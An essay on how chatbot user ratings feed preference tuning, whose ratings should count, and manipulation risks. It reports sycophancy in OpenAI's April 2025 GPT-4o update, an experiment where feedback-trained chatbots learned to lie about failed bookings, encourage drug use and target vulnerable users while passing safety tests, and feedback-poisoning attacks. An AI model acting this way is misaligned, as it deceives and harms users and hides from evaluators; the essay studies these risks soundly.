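# Whose ratings should count: open user feedback and protection against manipulation in AI training

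## How user ratings reach a model and what it means to count one

Most large AI chatbots let users rate an answer, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their developers can use these ratings in training so that the next version writes more of what people liked and less of what they disliked. Users of a chatbot mostly share the same language model, so one person's rating can change the answers other people receive.

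Developers therefore have to decide whose ratings count. A developer that takes every rating lets the public correct the company but also lets organised groups distort the model. Discarding or discounting the ratings of people the developer distrusts prevents some of this distortion, but it may do the same to honest people with unusual views, and it makes the developer's judgment of who is honest final.

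### From a click to a changed model

A user rating is a judgment on a model's output by someone using the product. The developer usually receives the conversation along with the rating. According to Anthropic's help page for its chatbot Claude, *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user clicks a thumb. Anthropic detaches the conversation from the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, clicking either thumb in ChatGPT lets the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training.

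The developer may then filter the data by removing some ratings or raters, and combine what remains. The next step is preference tuning, which is further training that makes a model more likely to produce responses people rated well. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the answer the user sees is drawn from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers. Preference tuning adjusts the parameters in small steps to make well-rated responses, and responses resembling them, more probable and badly rated ones less probable.

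One way ratings reach a model is through a reward model, a second model that developers train on ratings to predict how well people would rate responses nobody has rated. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta built one from the heart emoji, or Love reaction, that users can add to its Meta AI chatbot's messages. The team took a million responses from live traffic and labelled each 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not. The reward model learned from these labels to estimate the chance that a response would get a heart. The chatbot then wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, and the team used the best-scoring one to update it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The same training run also used two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, which were based on paid annotators' judgments and applied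 to separate prompts.

Meta tried three versions of the model on live users, with about a million prompts for each. The versions differed only in the weight on the heart score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3 against fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Hearts rose by 9.7% at the smaller weight and 28% at the larger, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. Even the larger gain is small in raw clicks, at about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. Still, ratings did change the model, and the size of the change depended on the weight the developer chose.

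The other route skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the thumbs themselves. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, a study of attacks through feedback buttons, used a method of this kind called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. For each rated response $y$ to a prompt $x$, training reduces the penalty

$$1-\sigma\left(f\,\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}-z\right]\right)$$

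where $f$ is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The fraction compares the probability of the response under the model in training with its probability under a frozen copy from before. The baseline $z$ measures how far the model has drifted overall on that prompt, $\beta$ trades the pull of the ratings against closeness to the old model, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. After a thumbs-up, the penalty shrinks as the response becomes more probable than it used to be. After a thumbs-down, it shrinks as the response becomes less probable.

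Neither route confines the change to the user who gave the rating or to the kind of conversation they rated. In Hilel and colleagues' laboratory tests, a couple of hundred ratings planted by an attacker altered a small model's answers to questions that contained none of the attacker's prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example of the same spread. The company traced a surge of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. As mentions of goblins increased under that personality during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI had designed that reward itself, and user ratings were not the cause. But a reward derived from ratings acts on the same shared parameters, so there is no obvious reason to expect its effects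 to stay within one kind of conversation either.

A rating can also change the chatbot without entering the training data. Before a launch, OpenAI shows a candidate model to a small group of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and they recommend using these scores as one of the checks that can block a release.

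### The weight of a rating

Suppose several people rate the same response. A developer can combine their ratings into one score:

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th rating, say +1 or −1, and $w_i$ is how much it counts. Open feedback is a policy under which any user's rating can influence training, with equal or nearly equal weight. If the weights are equal, $R$ is the plain average. Filtering sets some weights to zero. A developer can also use trust weights, which make one rater's judgments count more or less than another's.

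Suppose a response has 70 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, and 40 of the thumbs-up come from accounts that the developer finds suspicious. With equal weights, the score is (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4. If the developer filters out the 40, it is (30 − 30)/60 = 0. If the developer keeps them at a quarter of the normal weight, it is (30 + 10 − 30)/70, or about 0.14. The score changes even though every user's rating stays the same. Filtering also raises each remaining user's share of the total weight from 1/100 to 1/60.

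In practice a chatbot usually writes a fresh response each time, so many people seldom rate the same one. The reward model does the averaging instead, across responses that resemble each other. If it cannot tell a set of responses apart, it has to predict a single probability $p$ for all of them. With ratings coded as 1 and 0, the standard training objective is to minimise

$$-\sum_i w_i\left[r_i\log p+(1-r_i)\log(1-p)\right]$$

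Setting the derivative to zero gives $p=\sum w_i r_i/\sum w_i$, the same weighted average. Giving an example a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice.

Some weights therefore arise without anyone setting out to judge a rater. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share of hearted responses in their training set to 10%. This works out to each heart counting about 111 times as much as a response without one. Their labelling rule also gave a 0 to both a thumbs-down and no reaction, so clicking nothing counted as a weak vote against the response, the same as clicking thumbs-down.

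"Equal weight" is also ambiguous, since it can apply to ratings or to people. If every rating counts the same, a person who clicks 500 times has 500 times the influence of a person who clicks once. To give people equal influence, the developer must divide each rating's weight by the number of ratings that person gave, which requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic detaches feedback from user IDs, which protects privacy but would also prevent any weighting by person unless some other marker survives.

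People usually want to weight ratings unequally because of manipulation, which means rating to steer the model, whether or not the rating reflects the rater's own judgment of the output. Brigading is coordinated rating by many real people recruited for the purpose. Sybil accounts are many accounts controlled by one person or organisation. A sincere minority consists of raters who honestly judge outputs differently from most others. A cap on each account's influence limits a lone enthusiast who clicks 500 times, but does little against a brigade or Sybil accounts, because their clicks are already spread over many accounts.

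### Ratings that never enter the sum

A developer can exclude people without giving anyone a weight of zero, most simply by never asking for their ratings. OpenAI leaves feedback sharing off by default for every organisation in its "playground", where programmers try out its models. Members see a thumbs-down button only after an account owner turns sharing on.

Language and geography can also determine whose ratings count. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented a Meta chatbot placed on a public website to learn from the people who talked to it. The site was in English and open to adults in the United States. Someone who spoke only Hindi therefore had no influence on the system, even though no filter had rejected their ratings.

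It also matters which click a model learns from. Meta had thumbs-up, thumbs-down and hearts, and Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because this click had the strongest positive correlation with users coming back. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of that user being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Retention is a sensible business criterion, but the click that best predicts it may not be the one that best expresses what users think of an answer.

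Finally, a developer can weight all ratings equally and still override the result. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, although the users who tried it beforehand had seemed to like it. "It's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly," the company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

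### Users compared with paid annotators

Preference tuning developed around paid annotators, and its standard name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually refers to their work. In the broad sense, a rater is anyone whose rating may enter training, but annotators and ordinary users produce quite different data. An annotator typically compares two responses and picks the better one under written guidelines. The developer chooses the prompts, can check the annotator's work and can stop hiring them. A user brings their own question, sees one response and rarely clicks to rate it. Han and colleagues argue that annotators supply preferences that researchers have defined in advance, and that real users' goals and values often differ from these.

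Shuster and colleagues showed crowdworkers a sample of BlenderBot 3 messages that users had rated, and the crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the team recorded a dislike if any one of them disliked it. This rule lowers agreement on likes and raises agreement on dislikes. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the user or the crowdworkers were wrong. The team planned to investigate whether hostile users caused the disagreements, and to filter by user if so.

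### What developers disclose, and who rates

OpenAI has confirmed that thumbs data reaches training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which the company published in late April 2025, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals as part of how it teaches its models. Three days later, OpenAI said that the withdrawn update had added a reward based on thumbs data. The two statements leave unclear what part, if any, the thumbs played in training before that update. OpenAI also explained that the relative weighting of its reward signals shapes the model's behaviour, but it did not publish the weight on the thumbs or say whether it had filtered them. Anthropic's help page states that the company may train on thumbs feedback and gives no weights or filters. Someone who clicks a thumbs-down on either product cannot tell whether their $w_i$ is 1, 0 or something in between.

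Cursor, which makes a code editor, gives more detail about its method, which doesn't rely on rating buttons. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns $0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$ on average, so training favours suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company also converts users' responses into rewards for Composer, its coding model, and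 can release a new version as often as every five hours.

Feedback of this sort is a rating only in a loose sense, since a programmer who rejects a suggestion is getting on with their work and may not be thinking about training. Its advantage over thumbs buttons is that it comes from everyone who uses the feature, not only those who bother to click.

Users rate only a small share of messages. They gave hearts to 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, while users of the largest BlenderBot 3 model liked 4.0% of its messages and disliked about 3%, in a small deployment of some 9,200 messages. The buttons and the audiences differ too much for a direct comparison. These shares of messages also don't show how many people rate, because a small group of frequent raters could produce either figure.

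Even less is known about who the raters are. Han and colleagues report that hearts cluster in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and that users often leave one as a friendly way to end the chat. People debugging a spreadsheet, for example, are presumably underrepresented. Gizmodo, citing an OpenAI study whose data excluded minors, reported that 46% of ChatGPT messages came from users aged 18 to 25. That figure describes the people who write to ChatGPT, and those who rate its answers may be older, younger or more dissatisfied.

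## The case for open feedback as a democratic corrective

Supporters of open feedback want the public to be able to correct a developer that has made a mistake, even when the developer does not think it is one. Their argument has four premises:

1. People affected by a system have a claim to influence it.
2. Users meet failures that developers and paid annotators do not.
3. Developers and their annotators are unrepresentative of the people who use the system.
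4. Many independent judgments are more reliable than a few.

If these hold, developers should adopt open feedback.

The claim to influence is about fairness, and it would hold even if users' ratings did not improve the model. The other premises are about quality. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish the same two kinds of reason for letting affected people decide how an AI system should behave. Someone who cares only about quality should give up open feedback as soon as another method produces a better chatbot, while someone who cares about fairness may want to keep it even if the chatbot is somewhat worse as a result.

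Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2024) made the fullest proposal of this kind in *The Future of Open Human Feedback*. They object that feedback on conversations with language models stays inside a few companies. They propose a shared pool to which users of many specialised models would contribute, and they look to open-source software and citizen science for ways to keep volunteers involved. "Open" here mainly means that the data is public. Outsiders could use a public pool to check a developer's filtering, but the developer would not have to give every rating equal weight and could still discard half of the data.

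### The claim of people affected

This claim rests on what political philosophers call the all-affected interests principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in making it as an equal. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) defends a right to help govern AI through local AI councils, public audits and community-managed data.

Steingrüber and Baum explain why moral disagreement strengthens the claim. If a developer could prove that its chatbot's rules were the right ones, that would justify imposing them on everyone. On many questions nobody has such a proof, because reasonable people disagree about what is right and even about whether there is a single right answer. Giving affected people a say might supply the missing justification. But anyone making this argument must also show that a chatbot's training can coerce its users, that this coercion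 would be illegitimate, that a democratic procedure would make it legitimate, and that decisions by experts could not.

Chatbots affect people other than their users. A teacher who uses one to mark essays may click thumbs-up because the marking is quick, while a pupil who gets an unfair mark has no chance to rate it. Supporters can reply that counting users is still better than counting only the developer's staff and contractors. This is true when users and bystanders want the same thing, as when a nurse asks for a drug dose and the patient also needs it to be correct. When their interests conflict, giving users more influence can leave everyone else worse off. For example, a person who asks for a fake restaurant review will be pleased with a convincing one, even though it misleads diners.

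Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, doubts that AI creates a special demand for public participation. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) summarise his reasoning in *Beyond Participatory AI*, participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions. Coercive power, pervasive effects or people's involvement in a shared system of cooperation could justify it despite these drawbacks, but Himmelreich thinks AI adds none of the three. For example, a court that uses a risk-scoring program would be coercive without it.

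Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that hospitals, banks and courts now rely on AI so heavily that people in modern societies can't opt out of it, which is a kind of coercion even if no single program forces anyone. They add that the effects of a technology can't be separated from those of the society that builds and uses it. Their reply works better for AI as a whole than for any one chatbot. A user who dislikes ChatGPT's answers can switch to Claude or use neither, but a loan applicant can't choose which system the bank runs. The people with the strongest claim to influence a model are therefore often people who have no way to rate it.

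### What users see that developers miss

A user knows things that an annotator can't tell from the text of an answer, such as whether the code ran on their machine. Users also ask questions that nobody at the company thought to test. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical analysis of what annotators' judgments are for, Coyne (2026) similarly argues that often only people in a particular situation can anticipate how a decision will hurt them. Finding such harms takes a wide range of raters, and a small group may need more of them than its share of the population would give it.

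A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating conveys little of what the user knows. A thumbs-down can mean that the answer was false, rude, too long or a refusal, and users can click before finding out whether the advice works. The developer can recover some of the meaning from the conversation, but it can also find the fault there and fix it without training on the click. So users' knowledge is a good reason to collect feedback from everyone, but a weaker reason to weight every click equally.

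Weighting all ratings equally can hide a rare failure. For example, 1,000 users might rate answers that recommend the same dose of a painkiller. The dose is safe for most people, and 980 users click thumbs-up. The other 20 have kidney disease, which makes the dose dangerous for them, and they click thumbs-down. With ratings coded as +1 and −1, the average score is 0.96. If the prompts reveal which users have kidney disease, the reward model can learn to give the answers to those users a low score. If they don't, the 20 ratings will barely lower the score that all the answers receive.

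*To democratize or not to democratize AI?* (2024) recommends community-based strategies, which can bring in local knowledge, and argues that participation has to go beyond asking users for input. In the painkiller example, the developer would probably learn more from a short conversation with a patients' group than from another thousand clicks.

### Whether annotators and users are representative

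OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows that annotators can be unrepresentative by design. As Coyne recounts, OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences". They compared the judgments of people applying to be annotators with their own, and agreement below 75% counted against an applicant. The annotators' job was to apply the researchers' judgment to more cases than the researchers had time for. In a project the same year, Anthropic instead let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It didn't filter them by agreement, although it banned a few for very poor work. Neither example shows what the company does now.

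*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of groups of Americans. It found gaps about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and the models reflected the views of people over 65 especially poorly. Those models are several generations old, and the study doesn't show that annotators caused the gaps, since models also pick up opinions from the text they learn from.

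Users who click may be no more representative than annotators, because they select themselves. Suppose 1,000 people read the same answer, and 800 like it and 200 don't. If 1% of the satisfied readers and 5% of the dissatisfied ones click, the developer gets 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so an answer that 80% of readers liked has a negative score. More readers wouldn't fix this. At the same rates, a million readers would give 8,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, and the larger count would make the wrong result look better supported. A random sample of 1,000 readers, if they all replied, would usually come within about three percentage points of the true share who liked the answer.

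This looks like an argument for surveys rather than feedback buttons. Supporters of open feedback can answer that a survey lets the developer decide whom to ask and what to ask them, and that a corrective shouldn't depend on the company it is supposed to correct. Anyone can press a button without an invitation. I think this is a good reason to keep the button, but a limited one, because the developer also decides where the button appears and how much a click counts.

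A representative pool would not protect minorities by itself either. If 10% of users honestly want something different, equal weighting gives them 10% of the influence. Coyne notes that a developer may have reason to give extra weight to ratings from members of a minority group if the ratings are supposed to represent the public. This would make the feedback in some ways fairer but less open.

### When many raters beat a few

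The mathematical argument for large numbers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each of $n$ people is right with probability $p$. Suppose also that their judgments are independent, meaning that whether one person is right tells you nothing about whether another is. For odd $n$, the chance that the majority is right is

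$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ people are right, and the sum covers every $k$ that makes a majority. If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises towards 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judgments to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most come up right. If $p$ is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right in a larger group.

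The table shows the chance that a majority is right in three situations. In the last column, each rater is still right 55% of the time on average, but shared influences make the raters right or wrong together.

| Number of raters | Independent, each right 55% of the time | Independent, each right 45% of the time | Correlated, each right 55% of the time on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
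| 11 | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 74% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 75% |

For the correlated raters, I assumed that each person has a 60% chance of being right on three quarters of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, where something misleads everyone. A large crowd gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second wrong, so its accuracy can't rise much above 75% however many people join.

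Raters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but their votes remain correlated if they have seen the same evidence or share the same way of thinking. Chatbot users who read the same convincing but invented quotation may all believe it. A shared liking for flattery would also push their ratings in the same direction, as may have happened with the update OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

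Large groups can still be useful when their members' judgments are correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. It uses a weaker assumption about competence, which is that across the situations people face, their chance of being right exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The correlated raters in the table meet this condition. The condition fails if people are right 85% of the time on 40% of questions and 35% of the time on the other 60%. Each person is then right 55% of the time overall, but the majority of a large group is right on only about 40% of the questions, so a single rater picked at random would be right more often than the majority.

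A few people who coordinate can do the same damage. If 20 people who have agreed to give the wrong rating join the 101 independent raters whose majority is right 84% of the time, the right answer needs 61 of the 121 ratings. All 61 must come from the original 101 raters, and the chance of that is about 16%.

The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. This is true of whether a piece of code runs, but not of a choice between two styles of birthday poem. Counting ratings of the poems measures their popularity, which is useful to know but doesn't make the more popular one correct. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension here for people who want to democratise AI. If supporters argue that the public deserves a say because nobody knows whether moral questions have right answers, they can't easily also argue that a majority is likely to find the right answers to those questions.

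The theorem also doesn't favour the public over experts, since experts can vote too. Eleven independent specialists who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 92% of the time, more often than the 101 ordinary raters do. If some raters are known to be more accurate than others, weighting them equally is generally not the best way to find the truth. Large numbers of raters help most when the developer has no good way to tell who is more accurate and the raters' mistakes are mostly independent of one another.

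### How a rating differs from a vote

A chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lack the electorate, question and public count of an election, though people often talk about them as votes. Anyone with access can click, some people have several accounts, and the developer can decide afterwards whose clicks to keep.

A thumbs-up is also ambiguous. It might mean "I liked this" or "the model should answer everyone like this". Someone may enjoy a crude joke and still not want the chatbot to tell crude jokes by default. Coyne finds this problem even among paid annotators. If their instructions don't make clear whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views, the data mixes answers to different questions. Ordinary users generally get no instructions.

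As for the count, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes one, so users who think the company ignored them have no result to point to.

Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rating can have. It can extend the developer's own judgment to new cases, as at OpenAI in 2022. It can be evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or it can carry authority, which gives the developer a reason to follow it even if the developer disagrees and the rating is not evidence of anything. Coyne argues that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public, and that the developer probably also has to agree to be bound by their ratings. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from self-selected users, under terms that don't commit the developer to giving them any particular weight, meet neither condition. They are evidence, which a developer may reasonably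 weigh by its quality. They would have to meet Coyne's conditions before someone could argue that they deserve equal weight because they are votes.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about training on human feedback in general, arguing that it gives a chatbot's morally controversial answers neither enough justification nor enough political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum think this criticism is misdirected, because feedback training is a technique for putting judgments into a model, and a democratic body could supply those judgments just as well as a company could. Both views can be right about thumbs buttons, since feedback training is compatible with democratic control but adding a button doesn't create it.

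### Participation without power

Asking for ratings may be mostly for show if they have no authority. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described public participation as a ladder, and Maas and Moreno Inglés apply her ladder to AI. On the lowest rungs, people have no influence. On the middle rungs, officials consult them but give their views little weight. At the top, citizens share in decisions or control them. Consulting people without giving them power can still benefit a company, which may present its product as the public's choice. Critics call this participation-washing. Coyne similarly warns that a developer can appear to share responsibility for a model's harms with its raters while keeping nearly all the control.

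*Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that machine learning papers rarely say what they mean by democratising the technology, and asks researchers to define the term so they don't misrepresent how much control the public has. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings among AI companies: wider use, wider participation in development, shared profits and shared governance. These can conflict, because a public that shares in governance may choose to restrict access to a system. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* defines the core of democracy as a fair, free and equal way of making collective decisions, which wider access doesn't provide.

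Ratings do change models, whatever their formal status, as hearts did at Meta. That is more influence than many consultations achieve. But Meta chose how much weight hearts carried, and could have set it to zero the next day. Users also couldn't use the heart button to object to Meta training on their ratings. Maas and Moreno Inglés count the power to refuse a system altogether as part of real control, which a rating button can't offer. Some of the people who most object to a chatbot don't use it, so they never rate it.

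### Whether control belongs with governments

Himmelreich's more basic objection is that the call to democratise AI puts democracy in the wrong place. On this view, wide participation in AI decisions lacks a good justification, and it would overlap with existing institutions, use resources in ways that lead to injustice, and create its own moral blind spots. It would also be the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the call. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making more democratic. Someone worried about AI in hiring, for example, should press for an accountable regulator and needn't ask for a vote on the software.

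These objections concern ambitious forms of participation, and some hardly apply to a thumbs button. A click takes a second, so the burden on each user is tiny. The worry about blind spots applies more strongly, because a user judges one answer at a time and can't see what a million similar answers do to an election or a labour market, while a regulator can at least look at the combined effect.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, answer sceptics in general by identifying eight arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible at first but that they consider mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may still have real drawbacks. Maas and Moreno Inglés concede more to Himmelreich. They prefer representative groups to involving everyone in everything, but they think such groups need legal powers, and they want to explore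 different forms of ownership for AI companies.

Companies might also have their own reasons to share control. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that democratic processes can help a company handle controversial choices, such as a model's default behaviour on sensitive cultural issues. It also argues that, for several critical decisions, such a process would cost much less than losing public trust or complying with regulation after the fact. The processes it discusses are much more demanding than a rating button.

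Government control has gaps too. A legislature can decide whether chatbots may give medical advice, but it would struggle to notice that a new version has begun to recommend the wrong dose. A government that set a chatbot's answers on political questions would also have an obvious interest in the result. User feedback is faster and can come from people outside the developer's country, whom that country's voters have little reason to consider. These are reasons to use both, so that users can report problems and suggest corrections through ratings while public institutions decide what a company may do with those ratings.

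## When sincere ratings push a model the wrong way

Honest users can make a chatbot worse without meaning to. They click thumbs-up on answers that please them, and training makes such answers more common, including some that are bad for the people who liked them. This differs from manipulation because the users are giving their real opinions, so there is no attacker to find.

Sincere ratings can push a model the wrong way when what satisfies a user differs from what is in their interest. Satisfaction is how much a user likes an answer when they rate it. An answer is in their interest if it leaves them better off, and one test is whether they would still approve of it if they knew its consequences. Usually an answer that does one does both, since someone who asks for working code is pleased to get it. But a user who shows the chatbot a weak business plan may click thumbs-up on praise today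 and lose their savings next year, long after the click was used in training.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why sincere people reward bad answers: they like to have their views confirmed, they rate an answer before its long-term effects appear, and they can't see everything the chatbot did. Most users share these weaknesses to some degree, so collecting more ratings doesn't cancel them out.

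### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model, which reached all users by the next day, was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement. According to OpenAI, the model also fuelled users' anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, repeats a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

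OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) criticised this account as "relatively thin" and welcomed the much longer one that followed on 2 May.

In its longer account, OpenAI describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change was the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

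Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while each of two new signals scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the developer adds either new signal alone, with 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still wins by 0.74 to 0.66, so a developer who tested each signal separately would approve both. But if both are added at 20% each, the primary signal keeps 60% of the weight and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

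It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the model's shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It didn't report retraining the model without the reward based on these ratings, which would have tested their effect directly. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

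Before the launch, most of the evidence looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, though none of them tracked sycophancy. A small number of users had tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It launched, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

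The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model can do better on all three. The thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so the test partly checked whether training had raised the ratings it was designed to raise.

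OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days after the release. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Users helped expose the fault that their ratings had probably made worse. A person may like one flattering answer and still be uneasy after a weekend of them. They can describe that pattern in a written complaint, but not by clicking a rating on a single answer.

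The expert testers' doubts are limited evidence for trusting experts over ratings. Their warning was vague, and people remember it because it turned out to be right. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel that a model is slightly off when nothing is wrong with it. If they feel this about half of all updates, their doubts before this one were weak evidence of a problem.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction", which would help when people come to regret an answer they first liked, but not when they go on liking something that harms them.

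### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues had published evidence of a worse outcome several months before the GPT-4o update. They trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, they rated the conversations, and the researchers trained it on those ratings.

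The conversations covered four situations:

- Users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement.
- Users asked for a booking, the booking tool failed out of their sight, and they tended to react badly if the chatbot admitted it.
- Users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it.
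- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and rewarded agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The chatbot encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. Similar changes appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one over three times the chatbot's size.

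Every simulated user in these experiments was open to this kind of influence, which makes the results less surprising. The researchers therefore made the therapy conversations more realistic by having most users reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement to do harm. For each user in this minority, the chatbot saw a background that implied they were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in their conversations while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. The result also held when the background didn't mention gullibility.

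The majority's ratings didn't prevent this because the chatbot could treat vulnerable users differently from everyone else. Let $g$ be the share of vulnerable users, and suppose they rate harmful answers +1 and good answers −1, while everyone else does the opposite. If a chatbot treats all users alike, its average rating is $g-(1-g)=2g-1$ for harmful answers and $1-2g$ for good ones. With $g=0.02$, these are −0.96 and 0.96, so training favours good answers. But a chatbot that can recognise the vulnerable users and give each group the answers it rates highly gets an average of 1. Training therefore still pushes it towards harming the 2%, for a gain of 0.04, and the other 98% can't outvote them because they never rate those conversations.

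Personalisation makes a chatbot fit each user's ratings more closely, which helps only if those ratings follow the user's interests. In the painkiller example, the ability to tell users apart protected people with kidney disease because their thumbs-down reflected a real danger, but here it harms vulnerable people whose thumbs-up is mistaken.

Paid annotators are also safer than users in this respect. The conversations they rate usually reveal nothing about them, so the model can't learn to exploit their individual weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

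### Attempts to repair the training

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples from standard safety datasets to the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data.

They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to spot harm, a longer set of principles and a five-point harm score. In a further version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Removing conversations often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage the user from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. GPT-4o-mini was less able to recognise this as harmful.

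Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to reveal the problem. Even the most harmful chatbots scored much like the original model, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. Safety examples improved some scores without removing the harm. The sycophancy tests OpenAI added after April 2025 may therefore detect a model that flatters everyone but miss one that flatters only a few users.

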